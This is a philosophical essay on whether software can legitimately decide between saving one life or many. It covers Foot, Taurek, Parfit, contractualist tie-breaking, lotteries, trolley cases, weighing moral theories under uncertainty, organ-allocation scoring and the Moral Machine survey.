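# Can an AI system settle whether to save one life or many, and what would make its verdict legitimate?

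## What it means to settle a choice between one life and many

In a one-versus-many choice, it is possible to save one person or a larger number of people, but not both. The British philosopher Philippa Foot described a simple case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Doctors are about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug, and he will die without it. Then five more patients arrive, each of whom could be saved by a fifth of that dose. The doctors can save the one or the five. Foot thought most of us would, with regret, let the one man die, but other philosophers dispute that the numbers should decide the choice. Software now plays a part in choices that at least somewhat resemble this one. Transplant services use scores to rank patients for donor organs, engineers write rules for how an automated car distributes risk among the people around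 it, and people ask chatbots about dilemmas.

Suppose the doctors enter all six patients into a program and it returns "treat the five". That is a verdict, meaning an answer from a person, a rule or a program about what to do in a given case. Whether it settles the choice depends on what "settle" means. In the weakest sense, a procedure settles the choice if it produces an output the staff can act on, as a coin toss would. In a more demanding sense, it must find the answer that the moral reasons in the case support. In a third sense, a verdict settles the choice as a court settles a dispute: the losing side has reason to stop fighting and comply, even if it still thinks the judge got it wrong.

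One of these can easily occur without the others. A coin toss produces an output that isn't based on any reason. A philosopher might work out the correct answer, but the family of the single patient would have no obligation to abide by it. A court can permanently end a case with a mistaken judgment.

### Which choices really set one against many

Foot's drug case is a choice about rescue. She compared it to a hospital ward that is devoting all its resources to one dangerously ill patient when ambulances bring in the victims of a multi-vehicle crash. Whoever goes untreated dies of his own illness or injuries, so the doctors are only deciding whom to help, or in Foot's terms, weighing aid against aid.

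She set beside it a case with the same numbers. Several dangerously ill people will live only if doctors kill a certain individual and make a serum from his body. This is also strictly one against many, but here the doctors would injure someone in order to bring aid to others, and most people who would divide the drug among the five recoil from making the serum. Foot's explanation was that we owe one another non-interference more strictly than we owe help. Philosophers call a moral bar of this sort, one that holds even when more people would benefit from crossing it, a constraint. A program whose only inputs are the numbers of deaths on each side cannot distinguish the two cases. (Foot's runaway tram, the ancestor of the trolley problem, belongs with neither. The driver will hit either five men or one, so he weighs injury against injury.)

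Choices about risk are similar to choices between one life and many, but not quite the same. Foot remarked that in real life the man on the tram track might find a foothold and survive. She put that uncertainty aside to get at the principle, but an engineer designing a car can't. If one manoeuvre exposes a cyclist to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and another exposes each of five pedestrians to a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first and 0.0005 for the second. Whichever manoeuvre the car makes, nobody dies on at least 99.9 per cent of such occasions, so saving the cyclist does not rule out saving the pedestrians. Across millions of journeys, the second manoeuvre would lead to fewer deaths, though nobody can say in advance who would die. Foot mentions a policy with this kind of statistical risk, saying that most people think a country may raise its level of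 education even if the figures predict that more suicides will follow.

Ranking patients for an organ is different again, because no single allocation sets one life against five. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes US transplant policy, defines a "match run" in *Clarify Multi-Organ Allocation Policy* as a computerized ranking of candidates by medical compatibility and criteria set in policy. One liver ordinarily goes to one person, so each allocation is a choice between individual patients. The choice of ranking rule can still change how many people survive over a year.

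Patients who need two or more organs at once are a growing exception, because organs that go to them cannot go to others. OPTN's *Ethical Implications of Multi-Organ Transplants* (2019) counted 1,035 multi-organ transplants in the United States in 2017, up from 625 in 2012, excluding the two combinations (kidney with pancreas, heart with lung) that have their own waiting lists. Giving one patient both a heart and a liver may save that patient but leave two others, who each needed one of them, to die. When the second organ is a kidney, the person passed over usually survives on dialysis, but may spend years on it. The matter remained unsettled in two later documents. OPTN (2023) weighed giving lifesaving organs to several recipients against giving several organs to one, and according to OPTN's *Establish a Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy 2025* (2025), the existing policy had no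 standard order across the separate rankings for each organ.

### How a program reaches a verdict

*DecisionFlow* (2025), a method for getting language models to make structured decisions, has a medical triage version that makes the usual parts of a decision explicit. The model receives a set of options, a table of attributes and values for the people concerned, and constraints that rule some options out. It also receives an objective function, the quantity to be maximised or minimised, which here is a weighted sum of attribute scores. Another input, labelled "target bias", is an ethical principle in plain English. One sample principle favours "moral deservingness", which gives patients hurt while helping others priority over patients hurt through crime or their own neglect. The model uses the principle to give an attribute a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights are used to choose an option.

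Foot's drug can go through the same steps. Let the program predict each patient's chance of survival with and without treatment, and let the value of an option be the sum, over the patients it treats, of

weight of the patient × (chance with the drug − chance without it).

If the drug always works, nobody survives without it and every patient has a weight of 1, then treating the single patient is worth 1 and treating the five is worth 5, so the program selects the five. With the same patients and medical predictions, the result changes if the objective is to make the lowest chance of survival among the six as high as possible. If the five get the drug with probability *q*, each of them has a chance of *q* and the single patient has a chance of 1 − *q*. The smaller of those two numbers is largest when *q* is one half, so the program selects a coin toss.

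Somebody chose that objective, and developing the system involves many other choices. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify the points in a machine-learning system's development where people with a stake in it might want a say. The earliest is the decision whether to use such a system for the task. Then someone draws up the options. The coin toss above was available only because the options included a lottery, and a program that must name either "the one" or "the five" will never return it.

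Someone also chooses the inputs. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. If its designers count the value of the damage as well as the number and type of offences, the predicted hot spots move to business and financial districts. Similarly, medical facts can't settle whether a transplant program should include a patient's age, drinking or dependent children in the record.

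Whether a survival forecast is accurate is a factual question, but someone must first decide what to forecast. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses Barocas and Selbst's term "target variable" for the outcome that a program learns to predict. People roughly agree on which messages are spam, but they agree less on who is a "good employee" or what is a good use of a liver. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) lists proposed models that predict death on the waiting list, survival after the operation at anything from 30 days to five years, and years of life gained. A frail patient might do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

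Weights have the most visible effect. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues imagine a program that gives 70 per cent of the weight to urgency and 30 per cent to predicted survival. If patient A scores 90 for urgency and 40 for survival, and patient B scores 60 and 95, A gets the liver with 75 points to B's 70.5. With equal weights and the same patient scores, B gets it with 77.5 points to A's 65.

After the program has finished, a hospital has to make the last moral choice, which is whether to treat the output as advice, a default that a committee may override, or the final decision.

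### Rules written by hand and weights learned from data

Developers can write down such a program's priorities or have the program estimate them from examples. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, call these top-down and bottom-up approaches.

An advantage of written rules is that outsiders can read them. A patient's family can look up the 70 and the 30 and object to them, and the program will apply the same figures to everyone. The difficulty is deciding what the figures should be. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem for the top-down approach is choosing the principles, because moral theories compete and it is hard to justify picking one set of principles over another. Absolute rules are easier to program but lead to verdicts that most people reject. Principles flexible enough to be plausible, such as justice or respect for autonomy,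 are too vague to code and conflict with one another.

A program can instead learn from decisions that people have already made, for instance the past rulings of transplant committees. This is preference learning: estimating from people's choices how much weight they give to each feature of a case. A common version shows people pairs of patients and assumes that the probability of choosing A over B is

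1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

Here *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, say age, and *w*₁ is its weight. The program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so nobody has to state how much age matters.

Designers still have decisions to make when a program learns from people's choices. They have to select whose choices it learns from, and a program that learns from past committees will also learn their prejudices, as Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out. If a transplant service wants to improve access for a group that the committees neglected, it has to add that to the program by hand. The designers also choose the form of the formula. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants explained how they would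 choose between two kidney patients. Several ignored differences they considered small, even on a feature they cared about, and some dropped a feature once both patients were past a certain threshold. A plain weighted sum can't represent these habits, because it always gives two months of extra life a sixth of the credit it gives a year.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a mixed approach to allocating kidneys. Members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators name the features that should and shouldn't count, researchers tidy the list, and the program learns how much weight to give each feature from choices in which the features conflict. The program is meant to predict what people would judge if they were better informed and less biased. Its predictions may be evidence about what is right, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they don't aim to tell anyone what is really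 moral.

### Correctness, acceptance, legitimacy and authority

A verdict is correct when it is the one the moral reasons in the case support. Being correct does not by itself give anyone the right to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine a shrewd and caring investor who would manage a friend's finances far better than the friend does. Without the friend's consent, the investor has no right to take over the bank account, and the friend has no duty to hand it over.

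Acceptance means that people actually approve of a verdict or follow it. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Enron and Volkswagen, which were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. An impostor in a white coat who handed out Foot's drug by shoe size could briefly be trusted in the same way, even with nothing else in his favour.

Social scientists often call this kind of approval "legitimacy", following the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls that use descriptive and distinguishes it from the normative use, which concerns whether power is justified. In the normative sense, a verdict is legitimate when those who act on it are entitled to do so, whether or not it is the best one. For example, a pharmacist whom the hospital has properly put in charge of the drug might misread a chart in good faith and send the dose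 to a patient it cannot help. She was entitled to dispense it, even though the verdict was wrong and the other patients' families are furious. Those families do not have to obey her, however, and may get the drug from another hospital if one has it.

The two uses are easy to confuse. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 British adults, recruited online, about using AI in liver allocation, and 69.2 per cent found it acceptable. They wrote that such support, if confirmed, would give the practice democratic legitimacy. Under Stone and Mittelstadt's distinction, the survey measures acceptance, and inferring legitimacy from it requires a separate argument.

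Authority is the standing to decide for others in a way that gives them reason to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, with a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Drivers have reason to keep to 55 because the legislature set it, even if 60 would have been a better limit. Philosophers disagree about whether enough reliability could give an expert like the doctor the legislature's kind of authority.

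Authority on its own is harder to find. One possible example is a head of triage who must consult a colleague before redirecting a drug but gives the order without doing so. Her order is mistaken, the nurses dislike it, and she wasn't entitled to give it that way. Arguably, the nurses still have reason to follow it until someone overrules her, since a ward can't run if each nurse reviews each order. Many philosophers would dispute this description because they think only legitimate authority gives people reasons to comply. Writers also use the terms differently. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what power is used for, how its holders use it, and who they are. He uses "legitimacy" for the second question and "authority" for the third. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow his three questions but treat legitimacy as an answer to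 the third.

They also extend that question beyond the person at the bedside. They hold that anyone whose decisions about a system's design or use substantially affect other people's interests needs to be entitled to make those decisions, including outside firms and technical specialists. For a liver program, this would include whoever chose the 70 and the 30.

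## What moral theories say about a drug that can save one person or five

Most moral philosophers believe that someone who can easily save either one stranger or several has a duty to save the several. But according to *Saving lives, moral theory, and the claims of individuals* (Otsuka, 2006), that duty is surprisingly difficult to support with sound theory. Much of the debate is a response to the philosopher John Taurek, who denied that the duty exists.

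In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) adapted Foot's scarce drug case so that the person choosing owns the drug. All six patients are strangers to the owner, who has promised them nothing. Taurek said he would toss a coin, heads for the five and tails for the one. He would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

### Why Taurek would toss a coin

Taurek calls the single patient David and, in one version of the case, supposes that David owns the drug. Surely David may keep it. If someone urges him to give it up because five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and Taurek could think of no reason for David to prefer the outcome in which he dies.

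The drug could instead belong to someone who has no special duty to any of the six. Taurek thought that if David may put his own survival first, the owner may also put David first and give him the drug. If so, nobody has a duty to save the five just because there are five of them.

Taurek also argued from the common view that the owner may give the drug to David if he happens to know and like him. Liking someone is a weak reason. It wouldn't release the owner from a contract to deliver the drug to the five, so if it releases him here, he can't have had much of a duty to give it to them. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of course notes, points out that David must be no more than someone the owner knows and likes, because a real friend might have a right to the owner's help. Taurek is less careful and sometimes calls David a friend. A blog post, *Yeah, the numbers should count*, replies that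 the argument loses its appeal if David is only an acquaintance. It isn't obvious that the owner may favour a man he chats to at the bus stop over five other people.

Taurek takes this position because he cares about "the loss to the individual", and he can't see how to add different people's losses together. Each of the six stands to lose his life, and none of the five loses more than David just because four others die with him. Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, since together they are worth five times as much to him, but he doesn't care about people in that way.

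Taurek did allow numbers to matter in one way. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has to decide where to go first. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders. Before anyone knew where they would be, they could have agreed to use it to save as many people as possible, which would give each of them the best chance of being saved. But if the southerners already know they will always be in the minority, they don't have that reason to agree. A patient whose rare illness always requires the whole dose would be in the same position.

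### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) objected to Taurek's step from David to the owner. Most of us think we may give our own welfare some priority, but in Parfit's view that permission is "agent-relative", meaning it lets David save himself but doesn't let everyone else save David. Parfit tested this on a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Perhaps the second stranger may save his own arm and let the first stranger die, but it would be strange to conclude that a third person, who loses nothing either way, may do the same. Taurek accepted that conclusion, though Parfit could think of nobody else who held the view behind it.

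He also found sums of suffering less mysterious than Taurek did. A person who has fifty headaches suffers more than a person who has one. When fifty people have a headache each, there is also more suffering than when one person does, in the same sense of "more". People who add suffering up don't claim that anybody feels the total. If suffering could be added up only when a single person felt all of it, one could just as well require him to feel it all at a single moment, and then a long agony would amount to very little.

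This is a good answer to someone who says the sum makes no sense. But Taurek might accept that five deaths involve more loss and still deny that the extra loss makes the outcome worse. Parfit considers that reading too, and replies that it would make the suffering of a million people no worse than the suffering of one. Most readers will find that very hard to believe, but it may not persuade someone who would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving fifty.

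Taurek thought that giving each person an equal chance best expressed equal concern. Parfit's last point is that saving the larger number already gives everyone equal weight: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Both are plausible accounts of treating six people equally, so we can't choose between them by appealing to equality.

### Breaking the tie without adding people up

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, two American philosophers, looked for a way to save the five without summing anyone's losses. In Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and only individuals, one at a time, can object to a principle. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, discusses their argument with sinking boats. A is alone in one boat, B and C are together in another, and a rescuer can reach only one boat in time. The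 reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Compare A with B. Each will otherwise die, so their claims are equally strong. If only those two were in danger, the rescuer could toss a coin.
2. Now put C in B's boat. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, she does exactly what she would have done without C.
3. C can complain about this. A's claim and B's claim both affected the decision, because they balanced each other, while C's claim affected nothing. He could reasonably reject a principle with that result.
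4. So C's claim has to count for something. Since A and B already balance, C's claim breaks the tie, and the rescuer must save B and C.

With Taurek's six patients, one of the five balances David and four remain. None of the steps mentions a combined loss.

In *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000), Michael Otsuka objected that the argument still combines people's claims. C's claim only ties with A's when the rescuer compares those two alone, and so does B's. A loses only when the rescuer considers B and C together. C's complaint therefore appeals to a difference that he and B make as a pair, and Scanlon's theory excludes group claims of that sort. Rahul Kumar, another contractualist, answered that the argument pools no claims and B is simply lucky to share a boat with C. That may explain why A has no grievance against B, but not why A's claim should lose to claims that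 are each no stronger than his own. Brooks agrees with Otsuka that the argument combines claims in this case, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later admission that he had found this part of his book the least satisfactory. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, revisited balancing and tie-breaking after Otsuka's criticism.

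Kamm also argued by comparing outcomes instead of claims. It is equally bad if A alone dies or if B alone dies. It is worse if B and C die than if B alone dies. So it is worse if B and C die than if A alone dies. Brooks objects to Iwao Hirose's later version of this argument on the grounds that the rescuer can't save B without C, but people often compare outcomes they can't bring about. Taurek has a better reply, which is to deny the first premise. He is content to save either A or B, but it doesn't follow that the two outcomes are exactly equal in value. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one employer adds £100 to the salary, which suggests that the careers were never exactly equal. If A's death and B's death are related in that way, the deaths of B and C needn't be worse than A's. But a life is a much bigger addition than £100, so the comparison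 may not hold.

Otsuka does not side with Taurek, however. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, he tries to show that people who compare claims in pairs and refuse to add them up reason in a circle. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For each of the first three patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, each pill restores one limb. Suppose the fourth patient is due to get all three pills. Moving one pill to another patient restores two limbs to that patient and denies the fourth only one, so the doctor should move it, and for the same reason she should move the second and third to the other two patients. But the fourth patient has then missed out on three limbs compared with the original plan, while each of the others has regained only two. If claims are not added up, his is the strongest, so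 he should get all the pills back.

Some defenders of pairwise comparison say it was never meant for chaining choices together like this. In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen rejects another of Otsuka's arguments that Taurek's side is inconsistent but offers an improved one, so even critics of the view disagree about what is wrong with it.

### An injured technician and a football match

Adding claims freely also creates a difficulty, since many small claims could outweigh one serious claim. Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room during the broadcast of a World Cup match. His hand is mashed and he is receiving very painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thought that rescuers should free Jones immediately, however many people are watching. In *Philosophers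 and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) joked that the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

Adding up everyone's losses can't guarantee Scanlon's answer. Suppose missing fifteen minutes of football is a millionth as bad as an hour of Jones's shocks. With two million viewers, their total loss is twice his. Making the fraction smaller only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh him.

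Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) sets out a theory of limited aggregation, which adds up only the claims that are strong enough, compared with the strongest opposing claim, to be relevant. The test is whether a person could permissibly put her own smaller loss ahead of a stranger's larger one. A viewer could not permissibly leave Jones to the shocks to watch the match, so the viewers' claims are excluded, however many viewers there are. A person who will die without the drug may save herself rather than another, so her claim is relevant, and five such claims outweigh one. Voorhoeve thus decides which claims to count by using the same permission that Taurek cited in arguing against counting.

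Another explanation is that Jones comes first because he would be the worst off. Parfit had already tested this idea on choices between one large harm and many much smaller ones. He asked whether it would be right to save one person with arthritis from going blind rather than save any number of blind people from arthritis. In this case, each of the many would end up at least as badly off as the one if not helped, and the intuition that we should save the one is weaker.

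Under limited aggregation, the five get the drug and the viewers in Jones's case miss their match, as most people think they should. The theory has trouble with harms of intermediate severity. Enough cases of paralysis might outweigh a death, enough lost hands might outweigh those cases of paralysis, and so on down to sore throats, yet no number of sore throats outweighs a death. Voorhoeve accepts that how two options compare can depend on which other options are available. A program built on his theory therefore couldn't give each option a fixed score and pick the highest. It would need the whole set of options first, and someone would have to specify how strong a claim must be to count.

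### What a lottery buys

A weighted lottery is a compromise between Taurek's coin and always saving the five. The doctor draws one of the six names from a hat, and that person gets the drug. If that person is one of the five, the other four also live, since each of the five needs only a fifth of the drug. If *p* is the probability that the five get the drug, the expected number of survivors is 5*p* + (1 − *p*).

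| Procedure | David's chance | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 5 ≈ 4.33 |

The coin gives all six people the same chance, but it loses two more lives on average than always saving the five. In the weighted lottery their chances differ, but each person adds equally to their side's chance, and David still has some chance of being saved. Reich's *On Giving a Chance to Minorities* defends this lottery over both of the other procedures and mentions self-driving cars as a possible use. The lottery loses two-thirds of a life on average compared with always saving the five. With *n* people against one, its average loss is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which stays below one life however large the group becomes. The coin's average loss is (*n* − 1)/2,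 or 24.5 lives when there are fifty people on one side.

By these averages, the weighted lottery seems to lose few lives, but one time in six the doctor would have to let five people die after a draw she could have skipped. Parfit grants that there is some reason to give each person an equal chance. Doing so loses nothing when the choice is between two strangers. But he thinks saving five lives outweighs the case for tossing a coin, and adds that a lottery can't remove the unfairness of David's bad luck, only move bad luck to someone else. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers and equal chances both matter, so one doesn't have to choose between them. On that view, someone still has to decide how many expected lives a fairer chance is worth.

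People who would always save the five can also claim to treat everyone's chances equally. *Yeah, the numbers should count* considers the six before anyone knows which of them will need the full dose. Under a policy of saving the five, each has a 5/6 chance of survival. The coin gives each 1/2, and the weighted lottery about 0.72, so all six would choose to save the five. The post adds that it doesn't matter if they never had the chance to agree. David might reasonably think it does matter, especially if he has always known about his condition.

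### When saving the five means killing the one

In the cases so far, David dies of his illness if the five get the drug. In Foot's serum case, the doctors would have to kill him to make the serum that saves them. Someone can agree with Parfit about the drug and still refuse to make the serum, because Parfit's arguments for counting lives are about whom to help. They don't show that doctors may kill one person to save a larger number, and holding a lottery first wouldn't make the killing acceptable.

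The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem, used a series of cases to test Foot's explanation, that our duty not to interfere with people is stricter than our duty to help them. In her transplant case, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man and giving them his organs. In the footbridge case, someone could stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people think both acts are wrong, as Foot's explanation predicts. In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson replaced Foot's driver with a bystander who can throw a switch and send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Unlike the driver, who will kill somebody whatever he does, the bystander can do nothing and let the five die. If she throws the switch, she kills one person to save them. Foot's rule appears to forbid this,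 yet most people think she may do it.

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009. They found that 68 per cent would throw the switch and 8 per cent would not, while the rest gave another answer or none. Neither these votes nor the answers language models give to such cases show that throwing the switch is correct. To show that, one must explain why the switch differs from the transplant.

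*Tooley and the Trolley* quotes a summary of Thomson's early explanation, which is that the man on the side track has no more claim than the five not to be hit, while the healthy patient has a special claim to his organs because they are his. The paper then argues that this type of solution is morally unacceptable. By 1985, Thomson held that the bystander may turn an existing threat from five people towards one, so long as she doesn't do it by violating the one man's rights. She may therefore throw a switch, but not push the man off the footbridge, because pushing him violates his rights.

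Another common explanation is that the surgeon uses the healthy man as a means of saving the others, whereas the bystander doesn't need anyone to be on the side track. Thomson challenged this explanation with a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the man on it stops the trolley. The bystander now needs him to be there, but Thomson doubted that an extra stretch of track could make such a moral difference.

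Thomson later changed her mind about the switch itself. In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), she gave the bystander another option, turning the trolley onto herself. Most people would decline, and the bystander is allowed to, since morality doesn't demand that sacrifice. Thomson argued that she then can't decently impose on the man on the side track a sacrifice she wouldn't make herself, and that sacrificing him is no more acceptable when she can't sacrifice herself instead. A bystander who would give her own life may feel that the argument doesn't apply to her. Thomson's answer was that the man has no duty to give up his life either, and hasn't volunteered to. Her argument resembles David's question about why he should die for five strangers, though she used it to limit killing rather than to reject counting, as Taurek did.

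If Thomson's later view is right, Foot's simple rule is still correct and the bystander must not turn the switch. Her earlier view implies that some killings are permissible because they save more people. Philosophers also disagree about whether a constraint on killing applies no matter how many lives are at stake. German constitutional law prohibits some killings by the state regardless of the number.

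### Weighing the theories against one another

Since none of these disputes looks close to an end, a developer might have a program take several theories into account. William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend a method for this in *Why Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness?* (2020). The developer assigns each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true. Each theory gives each option a choiceworthiness, meaning how strong the reasons for it are according to that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *a* is

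EC(*a*) = C(*T*₁) × CW₁(*a*) + C(*T*₂) × CW₂(*a*) + …

where C(*T*₁) is the credence in the first theory and CW₁(*a*) is the value of *a* on that theory. The program picks the option with the highest total.

In the original drug case, this can give a clear result. Suppose the credence is 0.6 in a view on which only numbers matter and 0.4 in Taurek's. If Taurek's view is only that the owner may do either, nothing counts against saving the five, and the program should save them. If his view is that the owner owes David a coin toss, the result depends on how much the fairness of the toss matters. A toss saves three people on average, so saving the five is better by 0.6 × (5 − 3) = 1.2, while the toss is better by 0.4 times the value of its fairness. The program would toss the coin if that fairness is worth more than three lives.

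The serum raises the same problem with higher stakes. Give a credence of 0.6 to a theory that values killing David to save the five at +4, for the five lives gained and the one lost. Give 0.4 to a theory on which a constraint forbids the killing, and let its value on that theory be −*k*. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both. Then

EC(kill) = 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × *k* = 2.4 − 0.4*k*.

This is zero when *k* = 6. The program recommends the killing when *k* is 5 (a total of +0.4) and leaving David alone when *k* is 7 (a total of −0.4).

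Nothing in the calculation fixes *k*. On the second theory, killing may be far worse than breaking a promise, but that is a comparison within the theory. Multiplying all the theory's values by ten would leave its judgements unchanged, yet could change the program's verdict. The calculation needs an exchange rate between the wrongness of killing on one theory and the value of a life on another. If the constraint is absolute and *k* is infinite, even a one-in-a-billion credence in that theory is enough to forbid the killing.

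One reply from defenders of the method is that theories often have enough in common to provide a shared unit. Perhaps both theories agree about the value of saving a stranger when nobody has to die for it. If the constraint gives way when killing one person would save *t* people, defenders could then set the value of killing one person to save *n* at *n* − *t*. With five people to save, *k* is *t* − 5, and the program recommends the killing only if *t* is below 11. For someone who sets *t* at 100, *k* is 95 and the total is −35.6. This makes *k* much easier to interpret, but it assumes that a life saved has the same value on both theories. It also doesn't work for an absolutist, who thinks no number of lives would justify the killing and so has no value for *t*.

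In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord propose another method for theories that have no shared unit. They rescale each theory so that its values have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, over a set of options. If the set contains only killing David and doing nothing, *k* equals 4, and the program recommends the killing. Adding a third option, worth +10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, raises *k* to about 8.7, and killing David then comes out worse than doing nothing. To keep the scale from shifting from case to case, the three philosophers propose using a very broad set of options for every decision. But someone still has to choose that set, and the constraint's weight depends on the choice.

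They also point out that ignoring the stakes has its own problems. A program could follow the theory with the highest credence, which here means killing David. But if the developer splits that theory into two slightly different versions with a credence of 0.3 each, the constraint against killing has the highest credence, at 0.4, and David lives, even though nobody has changed their mind about killing. MacAskill and his co-authors note that infinite values also cause trouble for decisions under ordinary factual uncertainty, so the problem isn't specific to weighing moral theories.

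A developer who is unsure about *k* can also enter a range. If *k* is equally likely to be 2 or 20, its average is 11 and the program leaves David alone. The higher figure largely decides this result, so people would then argue about whether 20 was reasonable. MacAskill and Ord can fairly say that people who are unsure which theory is true still have to act, and that any method needs inputs. A hospital that can put its moral opinions into numbers can use the formula to work out what they commit it to, but not whether they are correct. David could enter his own credences into the same program and get the opposite verdict.

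## The Moral Machine and a verdict built from public votes

A hospital that can't agree on the numbers to put into such a formula could ask the public for them. In June 2016, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took this approach to car crashes by launching the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Much of the later work on using public opinion to set a program's moral priorities builds on this experiment, and researchers have also scored language models against its data.

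### Thirteen crashes at a time

Each dilemma showed two pictures of a car whose brakes had failed. The car stayed on course in one and swerved in the other, and each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. These were drawn from a set of 20 that included doctors, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In an example from the article, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. The user clicked on the outcome they preferred.

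Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them completely random. The other 12 covered six comparisons, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The website also varied at random whether the car had to swerve to spare a given group, whether that group was in the car or on the road, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones.

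The comparison of numbers comes closest to the choice between David and the five. Awad and colleagues put the same types of character on both sides and then added between one and four more to one side. The car might kill one woman, for example, or a woman and four other people. The smaller group therefore never contained a type of person who was missing from the larger one. (The extra characters came from the whole cast, so now and then the additional life was a cat's.)

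To separate the effects of the nine factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, a method in which many features vary at random and statistics show how much each one changes people's choices. For each factor they calculated

P(spared, given the feature) − P(spared, given the opposite feature),

averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. For young against old, the difference was 0.49. One side always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be about 0.745 and 0.255. In other words, users spared the young about three times in four.

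The measured preference for saving more people averages over everything else, so it combines dilemmas in which the car had to swerve into one person to save several with dilemmas in which it only had to keep going. That difference matters to anyone who cares about constraints, and people who agree with Thomson's later view of the trolley would answer the two kinds of dilemma differently. Users as a whole had only a weak preference for staying on course, so either few of them gave this distinction much weight or others outvoted those who did.

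### Whom people spared

The Moral Machine website collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Sparing more lives ranks second on the article's chart, ahead of age, which scored 0.49. The researchers also estimated this preference separately for one, two, three and four extra characters, and the estimate for two was about the same as the overall average. They concluded that the public would strongly support programming cars to sacrifice the few for the many.

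Users also tended to spare women over men, fit people over large people, and executives over homeless people, though these effects were weaker. About 490,000 users filled in a survey on their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for instance, but women did so more often.

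Awad and colleagues then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries, and the Eastern cluster contained Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others. The Southern cluster consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and a much weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

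The preference for saving more people was stronger in countries with individualistic cultures, which emphasise the distinctive value of each person. A reader of Taurek might have expected the reverse, since his concern for the individual led him to reject counting lives. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. People in countries with greater income inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly.

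### From clicks to a decision program

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, the first publication to use these data, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) note that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a car could follow. They propose that a program can decide anyway, by combining people's opinions. They intend this as a last resort, for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't dictate an answer.

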